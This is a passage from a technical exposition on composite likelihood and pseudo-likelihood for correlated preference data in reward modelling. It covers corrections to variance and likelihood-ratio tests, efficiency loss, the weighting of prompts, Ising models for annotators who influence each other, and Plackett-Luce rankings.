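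The remaining case is a single long dependent sequence, such as a time series, with no independent clusters. Varin and colleagues note that a central limit theorem may still hold if the sequence contains enough internal replication, meaning that distant parts of it are nearly independent. *Space-time modelling of extreme events* (2012) proves asymptotic normality for a pairwise likelihood estimate when dependence fades sufficiently over time. When dependence fades slowly, the limiting distribution can be different, as *Inference and forecasting for continuous-time integer-valued trawl processes* (2021) finds for a family of count models. Cox and Reid warn, and *Statistical inference for max-stable processes in space and time* (2012) repeats, that the estimate may not converge to the true value if dependence does not fade.

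In this regime, Yan, Beaumont and Prangle (2026, *Neural composite likelihood estimation*) cut a sequence into equal batches, use a neural network to estimate the likelihood of each batch, and multiply these estimates. Earlier proofs of normality for parameter estimates based on such products apply to particular models. Their own examples do not quite meet the conditions of those proofs, so they check the normal approximation by simulation. The variance usually shrinks in proportion to 1/L for a sequence of length L, but population geneticists conjecture a slower rate of (log L)/L in some cases.

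Preference data can move from the case of many clusters toward this last case when shared annotators and prompts link most of the dataset into a single cluster. Hansen and Lee exclude such crossed structures from their theorem and say that these structures require different methods.

### The composite likelihood ratio

To test whether the true value is θ₀, an analyst can compare the composite log-likelihood cℓ at its peak with its value at θ₀:

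W = 2[cℓ(θ̂) − cℓ(θ₀)].

With a full likelihood, W approximately follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables, one per tested parameter. This approximation generally fails for a composite likelihood, because the height of the peak reflects only H, while the error of the estimate also depends on J.

For a single parameter, the log-likelihood is flat at θ̂ and has curvature nH there, so W ≈ nH(θ̂ − θ₀)². The error θ̂ − θ₀ is approximately normal with variance J/(nH²), so W ≈ (J/H)Z², where Z is standard normal. In the example with five annotators, J/H is 2.2, so a test that treated W as a chi-square variable would reject a true hypothesis about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

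With several parameters, W ≈ n(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ₀). A suitable change of coordinates turns this into

λ₁Z₁² + λ₂Z₂² + … + λ_qZ_q²,

where the Zs are independent standard normal variables and the weights λ are the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J. Each weight is a variance inflation factor for one direction in the space of parameters. If H = J, all the weights are 1 and the chi-square distribution returns. For a test of only some of the parameters, Cooley, Davison and Ribatet (2018), in *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes*, give the corresponding weights. They are the eigenvalues of the sandwich variance for the tested parameters times the inverse of the variance that H⁻¹ alone would give them.

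A standard correction is to divide W by the average weight and compare the result with the usual chi-square distribution. For one parameter, this is exact in large samples. Suppose that 540 of the 1,000 judgments favored the first system and that the within-prompt correlation is again 0.3. The uncorrected W for the hypothesis of equal quality is 6.4, with a p-value of 0.011. Dividing by 2.2 gives 2.9 and a p-value of 0.088, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* (2016) applies the same idea to the likelihood ratio itself, raising it to a power that for one parameter equals H/J. In this example, that lowers the ratio from about 25 to about 4, which is below Fisher's threshold of 15.

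With several unequal weights, the correction matches the mean of the chi-square distribution but not its spread. If the weights are 3 and 1, for example, W/2 has the right mean of 2 but a variance of 5 instead of 4. A refinement named after Franklin Satterthwaite matches both by also changing the degrees of freedom. Here it divides W by 2.5 and uses 1.6 degrees of freedom. All these corrections depend on accurate values of H and J. *Empirical and Simulated Adjustments of Composite Likelihood Ratio Statistics* (Cattelan and Sartori, 2014) reports simulations with 30 independent replicates of a spatial dataset. Nominal 95% regions from Satterthwaite's method had 95.3% coverage with the exact matrices but only 89.1% with matrices estimated from the replicates.

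Keeping only one judgment per prompt makes H equal to J and so avoids the corrections, but in the example it raises the standard error from 0.096 to 0.144. *Note on information bias and efficiency of composite likelihood* (2016) points out that equality of H and J is neither necessary nor sufficient for a composite likelihood to be fully precise. For instance, counting every comparison in an independent dataset twice makes J twice as large as H but does not change the estimate.

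## How much precision is lost against full maximum likelihood?

In large samples, a composite estimate cannot be more precise than the full maximum likelihood estimate from a correct joint model. How much precision it loses depends on how closely the composite score follows the full score, which is the slope of the log joint probability. With the same correlation between comparisons, the composite estimate can lose no information in one dataset and most of it in another.

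### The upper limit on precision

Write u_c for the composite score of one cluster, u for its full score and f(y; θ) for the joint probability of outcome y. The composite score has mean zero when θ is the true value, and this holds for every θ:

Σ u_c(y; θ) f(y; θ) = 0.

Now differentiate both sides with respect to θ. The slope of u_c contributes −H, by the definition of the sensitivity matrix. The slope of f equals f times u, so it contributes the mean of u_c·u. The two contributions add up to zero, and therefore

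H = Cov(u_c, u).

For a single parameter, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the square of a covariance is at most the product of the two variances. The variance of u_c is J and the variance of u is the Fisher information I, so H² ≤ J·I. Dividing by J gives

G = H²/J ≤ I.

The relative efficiency G/I is the squared correlation between the two scores. If the correlation is 0.9, the efficiency is 81%, and the composite estimate needs about 23% more clusters to be as precise as the full one. The efficiency is 100% only if the two scores are proportional.

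With several parameters, *Note on information bias and efficiency of composite likelihood* shows that I − G is the covariance matrix of u − HJ⁻¹u_c, the part of the full score that no linear function of the composite score can reproduce. The bound holds for every combination of parameters because a covariance matrix never gives a negative variance.

### Lost precision and wrong standard errors

Relative efficiency is the ratio of the full-likelihood estimate's variance, 1/I, to the composite estimate's variance, 1/G. It is easy to confuse with the ratio of 1/H, the variance an analyst would report for the composite estimate by assuming independence, to its true variance, 1/G. As earlier examples show, either ratio can equal 1 while the other is far from 1.

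| Data and estimate | Relative efficiency | Reported variance as a share of true variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who each repeat their first answer ten times | 100% | 10% |
| 200 prompts with five annotators each, all judgments used | 100% | 45% |
| The same 200 prompts, one judgment used per prompt | 44% | 100% |

In the first row, the composite and full likelihoods peak at the same value, so the estimate loses no precision. In the other two rows, the benchmark is the best weighted average of the judgments, which by symmetry gives them all equal weight. Using one judgment per prompt wastes more than half the information.

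The sandwich variance corrects the standard error but does not change the estimate. Varin and colleagues warn that using it does not guarantee an efficient estimate, and that analysts have to investigate efficiency separately.

### When nothing is lost, and when a lot is

Mardia, Kent and colleagues (2009), in *Maximum likelihood estimation using composite likelihoods for closed exponential families*, identify models in which the composite and full estimates are identical in samples of any size. In an exponential family, the data affect the likelihood only through a fixed list of summary statistics, and the full estimate makes the expected value of each statistic equal to its observed value. The family is closed if every subset of the variables follows a model of the same kind, with the statistics that involve only that subset. Each factor of a composite likelihood is then maximized by matching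 the expected values of its statistics to their observed values, just as the full likelihood is. If the factors together cover all the statistics, the composite and full estimates are therefore the same. A pairwise likelihood can cover them only if no statistic involves more than two variables.

The normal distribution with unrestricted means and covariances meets these conditions. Now suppose every annotator compares the same ten pairs, and the analyst restricts neither the win rates nor the dependence between judgments. Full maximum likelihood and independence likelihood then also give the same estimate of each win rate, the observed proportion of wins. The Bradley-Terry model restricts the win rates by deriving many of them from a few item scores, so this result does not guarantee full efficiency for that model.

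Restricting a model can make composite likelihood less efficient relative to full maximum likelihood. Cox and Reid (2004), in *A note on pseudolikelihood constructed from marginal densities*, studied clusters of m normal observations in which every two observations have the same correlation ρ. Pairwise likelihood estimates ρ with full efficiency when the common variance is unknown, but when the variance is known, its efficiency at ρ = 0.5 is 99.5% for clusters of three, 84% for clusters of ten and 21% for clusters of 100. *Sparse composite likelihood selection* (2021) describes the same deterioration for pairwise and other common composite likelihoods when the data have many correlated dimensions.

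Knowing the variance of the observations can make the pairwise estimate of the correlation less precise, which never happens with full maximum likelihood. With clusters of three and ρ = −0.4, the formulas in *Note on information bias and efficiency of composite likelihood* imply that the estimated correlation has 2.2 times as much variance when the analyst fixes the variance of the observations at its true value as when they estimate it. The reason is clearest near ρ = −0.5, where the three observations almost always sum to nearly zero, so the ratio of their average product to their average square is almost exactly −0.5 in every sample. An analyst who estimates the variance uses this ratio, in which the overall size of the observations cancels. If the analyst fixes the variance, the estimate also depends on that size, which varies from sample to sample.

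For reward models, the precision that matters more is that of a feature's estimated weight, such as the weight on the difference in length between two responses. Suppose each prompt has m comparisons, any two judgments on the same prompt have correlation ρ, and win probabilities are near 50%. The independence likelihood is then as efficient as the best linear method if the feature has the same value in all comparisons on a prompt, or if it averages to zero on every prompt. It loses precision when the feature varies both between and within prompts. Differences between prompts are noisier because anything peculiar to a prompt shifts all its judgments in the same direction, while this shift cancels in differences within a prompt. The independence likelihood treats both as equally reliable, but a better method would rely more on the differences within prompts.

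The Kantorovich inequality, a standard result in matrix algebra, gives the worst possible efficiency for a single feature:

4(1 − ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (2 + (m − 2)ρ)².

At ρ = 0.3 this is 91% for two comparisons per prompt, 73% for five and 22% for 36. The worst case is when half of the feature's variation lies between prompts and half within them. A developer can check how close a dataset is to the worst case by splitting each feature's variation this way, which requires no model of the dependence beyond a rough value for ρ.

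Published results may understate the loss of precision. Varin and colleagues report many simulation studies in which pairwise likelihood was highly efficient, but they suspect that researchers are less likely to publish cases where the method did badly. They cite one such case, a rainfall model in which pairwise likelihood estimated the spatial correlation very poorly.

### Why more data can make the estimate worse

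An additional independent observation never lowers the information in the full likelihood, but it can lower the information in a composite likelihood. *Note on information bias and efficiency of composite likelihood* gives an example with three normal measurements of the same mean. The first two have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the third is independent of them with variance 2. If ρ is −0.8, the errors of the first two largely cancel, and their average has variance 0.1. Adding the third measurement to the independence likelihood raises the variance of the estimate to 0.144. Its efficiency relative to full maximum likelihood on all three measurements drops from 95% to 66%.

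The cause is information bias, a difference between H and J. The independence likelihood weights each part of the data by its curvature H, which is 2 for the first two measurements together and 0.5 for the third, so the third gets 20% of the weight. But the first two actually carry H²/J = 10 units of information, so the third should get less than 5%. If H equals J in each of two independent parts, the weights are right and the total information is the sum of the information in the two parts.

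Negative correlations this strong are probably rare in preference data, but positive correlations can have the same effect. Suppose a dataset has ten prompts with one comparison each for every prompt with 36 comparisons, the correlation within a prompt is 0.3, and the developer wants one overall win rate. Measure variances in units of the variance of one judgment. The ten single comparisons alone give a variance of 1/10. Adding the 36 others gives

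(10 + 36 × 11.5) / 46² = 0.20,

where 11.5 is the variance inflation factor, 1 + 35 × 0.3. The extra 36 judgments double the variance. They make up 78% of the data but share the peculiarities of a single prompt. Deleting them would improve the estimate, though giving them less weight would improve it more.

Larger pieces can also do worse than smaller ones. Another of the note's examples can be read as a survey in which each person picks one of four responses. The first two have probability θ each, the third has θ/5, and the fourth has the rest. For each of the first three responses, the data record whether the person picked it. At θ = 0.4, the independence likelihood, which uses these three records one at a time, is 92% efficient, while the pairwise likelihood, which uses them two at a time, is 87% efficient.

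The full likelihood depends on how many people picked any of the first three responses, and gives each of those picks equal weight. The independence likelihood gives a pick of the third response 0.65 times the weight of a pick of the first, and the pairwise likelihood gives it 0.56 times the weight. Each factor of the pairwise likelihood contains more information than a factor of the independence likelihood, but the factors overlap, and their curvatures are a poor guide to how much each one adds. Which of these two methods is more efficient depends on the model. Pairwise likelihood is more efficient if the third response is more likely than the first two.

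### Weighting prompts of unequal size

Choosing better weights corrects information bias. Multiplying a composite score by H/J makes its curvature equal to its variance. Rescaling the whole score this way does not change the estimate, but rescaling each prompt group's score separately before adding them gives the groups optimal relative weights.

For a prompt with m equally correlated comparisons that all estimate the same win rate, H/J is the inverse of the variance inflation factor. The best weight per comparison is therefore proportional to

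1 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Hermans, Nassiri and colleagues (2018), in *Clusters with unequal size*, derive the same weights for the mean of correlated normal data, where the weights reproduce the full maximum likelihood estimate. Every comparison counts equally if ρ = 0, while every prompt counts equally if ρ = 1, because further comparisons on a prompt then only repeat the first.

Suppose half the prompts have one comparison, half have 36, and the correlation is 0.3. If the only comparison on a prompt has a weight of 1, each comparison on a prompt with 36 should have a weight of 1/11.5, or 0.087, for a total of 3.13. Even a prompt with unlimited comparisons would have a total weight of only 1/0.3, or 3.33.

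To compare weighting schemes, take one prompt of each kind. If the large prompt has total weight W, the variance of the weighted average is

(1 + W² × 11.5/36) / (1 + W)².

| Weighting | Total weight of a prompt with 36 comparisons | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison equally | 36 | 80% |
| Formula with ρ = 0.1 | 8 | 91% |
| Formula with the true ρ = 0.3 | 3.13 | 100% |
| Formula with ρ = 0.5 | 1.95 | 95% |
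| Every prompt equally | 1 | 73% |

Whether it is better to count every comparison equally or every prompt equally depends on the mix of small and large prompts. With ten small prompts for every large one, the first scheme is only 38% efficient and the second is 89% efficient. A rough guess at the correlation is enough to recover most of the loss.

InstructGPT weights every ranking equally, which would be optimal if the comparisons from a ranking were perfectly correlated, but they are not. The 73% figure does not apply directly to InstructGPT because the pairs from one ranking involve different responses and have unequal correlations. The formula also assumes that large and small prompts have the same win rate. If they do not, changing the weights changes the quantity being estimated.

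Hermans and colleagues tried several weighting schemes on the body weights of mouse fetuses from three toxicity studies, with litters as the clusters. The correlations within litters were high, from about 0.4 to 0.8. Weighting every litter equally gave almost the same means as full maximum likelihood. Weights based on separate variance estimates for each subsample did less well. In one study they moved the estimated mean from 0.841 to 0.902, about three standard errors. These weights depend on the outcomes, so the argument that the score has mean zero no longer justifies the estimate. It is safer to estimate a single correlation from all the clusters and put it into the formula.

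Pairwise likelihoods also need the factor of 1/(m − 1) that corrects for double counting. *On weighting of bivariate margins in pairwise likelihood* (Joe and Lee, 2009) found that this factor alone, which many analysts use, suits only weak dependence. As Varin and colleagues report, Joe and Lee's compromise is

1 / [(m − 1)(1 + 0.5(m − 1))],

which is the usual factor times the weight above with ρ = 0.5. They found that it worked well across a range of models. The best weights also depend on the parameter. Weighting by cluster size helps to estimate means, but an unweighted pairwise likelihood can be better for estimating the dependence itself.

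### Choosing which pieces to include

Leaving some pieces out is an extreme form of weighting, and for time series the choice of which to keep can greatly affect precision. *Composite Likelihood* (Reid, 2012) shows this with two simple models. In a first-order autoregressive model, where each value depends directly on the one before it, a pairwise likelihood of consecutive values is fully efficient, while one that includes all pairs gives highly variable estimates. In a first-order moving-average model, where neighboring values share a random shock, using only consecutive pairs is very inefficient. Whether to use only the closest pairs therefore depends on the form of dependence.

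Lindsay and colleagues found no universal rule that combines the pieces with little computation and is also statistically efficient. Later work treats the combination as an optimization problem. *Fast construction of efficient composite likelihood equations* (2017) chooses weights that bring the composite score as close as possible to the full score, with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to zero, which removes pieces that add mostly noise. *Fast construction of optimal composite likelihoods* (2021) minimizes the same kind of distance under a limit on computation.

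The analyst can minimize the squared distance to the full score even though nobody can compute that score. Apart from a constant that does not affect the choice of weights, the distance depends on the full score only through its covariance with each piece's score. By the identity used to prove the efficiency bound, that covariance is the piece's own Fisher information. The analyst therefore needs only the variances and covariances of the pieces' scores, which they can estimate from independent clusters. For equally correlated comparisons on one prompt, minimizing this distance without a penalty again gives the weight 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With many different pieces, there are many covariances to estimate, and errors in the estimates can cancel the gain in precision.

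### Using a random part of the pieces

When there are too many pieces to compute, an analyst can draw some at random. Suppose they keep each comparison with probability π and discard the rest for good. The variance inflation factor J/H then becomes

1 + π(J/H − 1),

because comparisons that depend on each other are less likely to stay in the data together. In the example with 200 prompts and five annotators each, keeping a random fifth of the judgments lowers the factor from 2.2 to 1.24, so the usual standard error is nearly right. But the true standard error rises from 0.096 to 0.161. Choosing exactly one judgment per prompt uses the same number of judgments on average and gives 0.144.

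Dillon and Lebanon (2010), in *Statistical and Computational Tradeoffs in Stochastic Composite Likelihood*, randomly select pieces of the likelihood, mixing those that need little computation with those that need more. They tested this on a Boltzmann machine with five binary variables and a parameter for each pair, ten in all. The pseudo-likelihood needed less than half the computation of the full likelihood, but its estimate had 183% of the full estimate's variance. Selecting each piece of the pseudo-likelihood with probability 0.7 and each piece covering two variables with probability 0.3 reduced the variance to 148%. This took more computation than the pseudo-likelihood but less than the full likelihood.

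These percentages are much larger than the loss per parameter, because Dillon and Lebanon measure variance by the determinant of a covariance matrix, which in effect multiplies the losses of all ten parameters together. The tenth root of 1.83 is 1.06, so the pseudo-likelihood increases the variance by about 6% per parameter, and the mixture increases it by about 4%. The 4% figure may be slightly too low, because the paper's main variance formula omits the noise from the random selection.

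Alfonzetti, Bellio and colleagues (2023), in *When Composite Likelihood Meets Stochastic Approximation*, draw new pieces at every step of the optimization instead of fixing a subset at the start. This is stochastic gradient descent, the method that developers use to train neural networks, except that the final estimate is the average of the parameter values along the way. Because the draws are always new, no piece is lost for good, and the added noise shrinks as the optimization continues. After T steps on n clusters, the variance of the estimate is approximately

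H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n + H⁻¹VH⁻¹/T.

The first term is the usual sandwich variance and the second is noise from the optimization. The matrix V depends on how the analyst draws the pieces for each step. If each step uses all the pieces of one randomly chosen cluster, V equals J. If it uses the same number of pieces scattered across the dataset, V equals H, because pieces from different clusters are independent. Scattering the pieces therefore produces less noise than using a whole cluster when comparisons in a cluster are positively correlated, and more when they are negatively correlated.

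For the 200 prompts with five annotators each, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Judgments used in each step | 200 steps | 2,000 steps | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five on one prompt | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| Five from anywhere in the dataset | 0.115 | 0.098 | 0.096 |

After 200 steps, which take as much computation as one pass through the data, scattering removes about half of the excess over 0.096. After 2,000 steps, the choice hardly matters. A developer who stops early should include the second term in the variance, because the sandwich variance alone would be too small.

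The comparison assumes that pieces scattered across clusters take no more computation than pieces from one cluster, which is often untrue for reward models. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons from nine reward computations, whereas 36 comparisons from different prompts need 72. The result also assumes a fixed number of parameters and an average log-likelihood with a single peak. It covers random noise around that peak, but not the overfitting that InstructGPT's researchers found when they shuffled the pairs from their rankings.

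## What does pseudo-likelihood offer when a classifier's labels depend on each other?

The independence likelihood leaves dependence out of the fitted model, but the analyst sometimes wants to learn the dependence too. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Panageas (2019), in *Regression from Dependent Observations*, describe an American study in which students in grades 7 to 12 named up to ten friends and answered questions about their lives. A classifier that predicts a student's behavior may need the friends' behavior as well as the student's own features. Similarly, a classifier that predicts an annotator's vote may need the other annotators' votes if the annotators see each other's votes.

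A standard model for such labels is the Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. Each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. Write hᵢ = θ·xᵢ for the contribution of item i's own features, Aᵢⱼ for the known strength of the link between items i and j, and β for the overall tendency of linked labels to agree. The joint probability is

P(y) = exp(Σ hᵢyᵢ + β Σ Aᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ) / Z,

where the second sum counts each linked pair once. The normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it is the sum of the numerator over all 2ⁿ patterns of labels. Four items have 16 patterns and 300 items have about 10⁹⁰. Shortcuts exist for simple structures such as chains, but in general the cost of the full likelihood grows exponentially with the number of labels, as the review *Inverse statistical problems* (2017) points out.

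Pseudo-likelihood avoids Z. Once all the other labels are given, only two patterns remain, one with yᵢ = +1 and one with yᵢ = −1, and Z cancels from their ratio. This leaves

P(yᵢ = +1 | all other labels) = σ(2hᵢ + 2βmᵢ), where mᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ.

This is a logistic regression with the weighted sum of the neighbors' labels, mᵢ, as one more feature, so ordinary logistic regression software can compute the estimate by treating the n items as n rows of data.

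### Four annotators in a ring

Suppose four annotators sit in a ring and judge the same two responses, A and B. Each can see the votes of the two people next to them. A vote for A is +1 and a vote for B is −1. Let 2h = 0.5, so the difference between the responses alone gives log-odds of 0.5 in favor of A. Let 2β = 1, so each neighbor's vote moves the log-odds by 1 toward the response that neighbor chose.

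| Votes for A | Patterns | Numerator of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 20.09 | 55.6% |
| Three | 4 | 1.65 | 18.3% |
| Two, side by side | 4 | 1.00 | 11.1% |
| Two, opposite each other | 2 | 0.14 | 0.7% |
| One | 4 | 0.61 | 6.7% |
| None | 1 | 2.72 | 7.5% |

The numerators of all 16 patterns add up to Z = 36.1. An annotator votes for A with probability 92% if both neighbors do, 62% if only one does, and 18% if neither does.

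Suppose the first three annotators vote for A and the fourth votes for B. The full likelihood is 1.65/36.1, or 0.046. The pseudo-likelihood is the product of each annotator's probability of voting as they did, given their neighbors' votes. This probability is 0.92 for the second annotator, who agrees with two A voters, 0.62 each for the first and third, whose neighbors are split, and 0.076 for the fourth, who disagrees with two A voters. The product is 0.027. The fourth probability can be calculated without Z because, given the first three votes, only two patterns are possible. Their numerators are 20.09 and 1.65, so the probability is 1.65/(20.09 + 1.65), or 0.076.

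### One network instead of many clusters

The proof of approximate normality for independent clusters does not help with a friendship network, which is often a single connected cluster that the analyst observes once. Pseudo-likelihood partly makes up for this because the score terms of unlinked items are uncorrelated, even if every label in the network is correlated with every other. Item i's term is a multiple of yᵢ minus its mean given all the other labels. If items i and j are not linked, j's term does not contain yᵢ, so it is constant once we fix every label except yᵢ. The product of the two terms then has mean zero. If the number of links per item is bounded, the variance of the total score therefore grows only in proportion to n, much as it would with independent data.

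Stuart Geman and Christine Graffigne proved in 1986 that the pseudo-likelihood estimate converges to the true value as a single lattice grows. Janžura's proof in *Asymptotic Results in Parameter Estimation for Gibbs Random Fields* (1997) shows why. If the links and parameters are the same everywhere, the log-pseudo-likelihood per site is an average of one function over many small neighborhoods, and this average converges as the lattice grows.

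Strong agreement between labels leads to a phase transition, where the conditional probabilities do not determine a unique joint distribution (Csiszár and Talata, 2006). For instance, most labels may be +1 in one distribution and −1 in another, and a single lattice shows only one of them. The pseudo-likelihood estimate still converges because it uses only the conditional probabilities, which are the same in both distributions. Comets (1992), in *On Consistency of a Class of Estimators for Exponential Families*, proved that the maximum likelihood estimate is also consistent. When Janžura wrote, however, proofs that the maximum likelihood estimate is normal and efficient covered only the case without phase transitions. For pseudo-likelihood, Janžura showed that the limiting distribution is normal or a mixture of normals.

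*Pivotal CLTs for Pseudolikelihood via Conditional Centering in Dependent Random Fields* (Deb, 2025) extends the theory from lattices to general networks, whether each item has a few links or thousands. The main condition is that each item's total link weight stays bounded. The paper estimates the score's variance from the observed labels by adding up their conditional variances, plus a term for each linked pair that depends on how much one label shifts the expected value of the other. The score divided by the resulting standard error is approximately standard normal, provided this variance does not vanish.

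The estimate need not be normally distributed. In Deb's example, the labels form two equal groups, and each label tends to disagree with those in the other group. If this tendency is strong enough, the network settles at random into one of two states that carry different amounts of information. Across repeated datasets, the estimates then follow a mixture of two normal distributions with different variances. Confidence intervals can still be valid because the standard error reflects the state that occurred.

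### Conditions for logistic regression on a network

In a regression, every item has its own features, so the network does not look the same everywhere. Daskalakis and colleagues nevertheless prove that one set of n labels is enough to estimate both θ and β with errors of order 1/√n, the same rate as for independent labels. They assume that the analyst knows the links, that the features are bounded and not redundant, and that θ and β are bounded. Two further conditions concern the links:

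- The absolute link weights of each item add up to at most 1. This prevents a single label from changing the score too much, and keeps the neighbors from drowning out the features.
- The squared link weights of the whole network add up to at least a fixed multiple of n. This makes mᵢ vary between items, which is necessary to separate β from the effects of the features.

A platform that shows everyone the same running tally would violate the second condition. Suppose 1,000 annotators judge one pair of responses, each link has weight 1/1,000, and 77% vote for A. Then mᵢ is about 0.54 for everyone, and the data determine only the sum 2h + 1.08β, which is about 1.21. It could be that 77% of the annotators would have chosen A on their own, without influencing each other (β = 0), or that only 53% would have and seeing the tally raised the share to 77% (β = 1). No method can reliably separate these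 explanations, however many people vote on this pair. Many small groups would be more informative, because their tallies differ by chance. In a large, densely linked network, it also helps if some items have many more links than others. Deb gives the joint normal distribution of the two estimates for this case. If β is known, Daskalakis and colleagues do not need the condition on squared weights.

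The 1/√n rate omits constants that can be large. In general, the guaranteed error grows exponentially with the number of features d, as it does in the corresponding bound for independent labels. If the product of the sizes of θ and the feature vectors is bounded, the guaranteed error is of order √(d/n) instead. For a reward model with 4,096 weights, √(d/n) falls to 0.1 only at about 410,000 labels.

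Later work relaxes other parts of the model. *Statistical Estimation from Dependent Data* (2021) replaces the weighted sum θ·x with a general function of the features, and *High Dimensional Logistic Regression Under Network Dependence* (2021) deals with large numbers of features. Csiszár and Talata use pseudo-likelihood to choose the neighbors too, when the links on a lattice are unknown.

*The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) proves consistency for large networks under Dobrushin's condition, a common definition of weak dependence. The condition requires the influences of all other labels on any one label to add up to less than 1. In the ring, one neighbor's vote changes an annotator's probability of choosing A by at most 44 percentage points, from 18% to 62%. Each annotator has two neighbors, so the influences add up to 0.88 and the ring narrowly meets the condition.

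### Precision when the model is right

If the model is correct, full maximum likelihood is at least as precise as pseudo-likelihood in large samples. Besag compared the two methods for Gaussian fields in 1977. In the simplest such field, the values lie along a line, and the conditional mean of each is a multiple β of the sum of its two neighbors. If the variance is also unknown, the relative efficiency of pseudo-likelihood for β is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between neighboring values, so it is 96% at r = 0.2 and 75% at r = 0.5. Efficiency drops faster with r on a square grid, where each value has four neighbors. At r = 0.27 it is about 71%, compared with 93% on the line.

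With many independent rings of four annotators and the parameters used above, the efficiency is 83% for h and 77% for β. The standard errors that logistic regression software usually reports would be 59% too large for h and 17% too small for β. The standard error for h would be too large because an unexpected vote for A raises the predicted chance that the neighbors vote for A, which makes the score terms of linked annotators negatively correlated even though their votes are positively correlated.

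Deb proves that pseudo-likelihood reaches the full Fisher information in large, dense networks where all items have about the same total link weight, as long as either β or the common value of h is known and h is not zero. In sparser networks, an analyst can use more computation to gain precision by replacing single labels with blocks of labels, each conditioned on the labels around it. Janžura shows that the estimate approaches the maximum likelihood estimate as the blocks grow.

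### Precision when the model is wrong

Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, compare pseudo-likelihood with the full conditional likelihood, which is the joint probability of all the labels given the features, and with a generative likelihood, which also models the features. They judge each method by its log-loss, the negative log-probability that the fitted model gives to all the labels of a new example.

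If the model is correct, the generative method is the most precise and pseudo-likelihood is the least. In simulations with a small, correct model, pseudo-likelihood's error grew as the labels became more strongly linked, while the full conditional likelihood's error stayed the same. If the model is wrong, the full conditional likelihood is best in large samples, because it maximizes the same quantity the test measures. It converges to the best parameter value in the model, and its excess loss over that value shrinks like 1/n. Pseudo-likelihood generally converges to a different value, so part of its disadvantage remains however much data there is.

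The disadvantage was slight when Liang and Jordan trained models on 38,000 real sentences to label each word's part of speech. The models were certainly wrong, since they related each label directly only to its word and the adjacent labels.

| Method | Test accuracy | Test log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full conditional likelihood | 95.6% | 3.12 |
| Pseudo-likelihood | 95.5% | 3.17 |
| Generative likelihood | 93.5% | 4.95 |

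The order can reverse in small samples. Liang and Jordan trained on 1,000 artificial sentences from a correct model, and their results table shows 89.1% accuracy for pseudo-likelihood and 87.9% for the full conditional likelihood, although their text ranks the two the other way round. Large-sample theory is a poor guide here anyway, because there are about two million features. *Learning Mixed Graphical Models* (2012) reports that pseudo-likelihood beat maximum likelihood in all its comparisons of the two, even on the measure that maximum likelihood optimizes, and attributes this to limited data and a wrong model.

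A reward model normally predicts a comparison without other people's votes as input, so matching the training objective to the test also favors the independence likelihood.

### What the coefficient means

In the ring, 2h = 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance of choosing A, but each annotator chooses A 77% of the time overall, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.21. With enough data, a pseudo-likelihood fit would converge to 0.5 and an independence likelihood fit to 1.21. Both are correct, but 0.5 is the log-odds of choosing A when the neighbors' votes cancel out, and 1.21 is the log-odds when those votes are unknown.

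The effects of features differ in the same way. Suppose an improvement to response A raises 2h from 0 to 0.5. Every annotator in the ring sees the better response, so each becomes more likely to choose A and also makes their neighbors more likely to choose it. Together, these effects raise the overall log-odds from 0 to 1.21. The amplification arises only because the annotators share the feature. If something changes for one annotator alone, such as their expertise, the overall log-odds of that annotator's vote change by exactly the coefficient.

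### When preference data fit this form

The Ising model suits annotators who see each other's votes and can revise their own. If they take random turns to reconsider, and each votes according to the logistic formula given the others' current votes, the votes eventually follow the Ising distribution. Any two annotators must influence each other equally. In that setting, 62% is the probability that an annotator working alone would choose A, so pseudo-likelihood can separate people's own judgments from herding.

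If people vote once, in order, and see only the earlier votes, the full likelihood is a simpler method. It is the product of each vote's probability given the votes before it, and it too can be fitted as a logistic regression, with only the earlier votes as added features.

Many annotators never see each other's votes, but their votes are correlated through shared causes such as an ambiguous prompt. An Ising model can still describe these correlations. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses one to combine the votes of AI judges, whose errors are correlated because the judges share training data, prompts and ways of failing. But when the dependence comes from shared causes, the coefficient no longer describes how a judge would vote alone. If the other three annotators were removed, the fourth would still choose A 77% of the time.

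A developer who has groups of different sizes can check for this by comparing A's win rate across them. Under the Ising model with 2h = 0.5 and 2β = 1, A wins 62% of the votes of single annotators, 67% in linked pairs and 77% in rings of four. If the dependence comes only from shared causes and the groups judge similar comparisons, A's win rate should be the same in all three.

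## What happens when a ranking is split into pairwise comparisons?

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the full likelihood of a ranking is easy to compute, but an analyst can still split each ranking into pairs and treat the pairs as independent, a method called rank breaking. By comparing it with the full likelihood, we can calculate exactly how much accuracy rank breaking loses.

### The Plackett-Luce model

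The model gives each item a positive weight w, the exponential of its item score. The annotator first picks the best item, and each item's chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total weight. The annotator then picks the next best from the remaining items by the same rule, and so on. For three items,

P(A > B > C) = w_A/(w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B/(w_B + w_C).

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, this is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38.1%. The six possible rankings have these probabilities:

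| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A > B > C | 38.1% |
| A > C > B | 19.0% |
| B > A > C | 22.9% |
| B > C > A | 5.7% |
| C > A > B | 9.5% |
| C > B > A | 4.8% |

A ranks above B in three of these rankings, which have a total probability of 2/3. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability, 4/(4 + 2). The two always agree because, at the first step where the annotator picks either A or B, the chances of picking A and B are in the ratio w_A to w_B, whatever other items remain. The pick is therefore A with probability w_A/(w_A + w_B), which equals σ(u_A − u_B), however many items the annotator ranks.

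### Which pairs give the right answer

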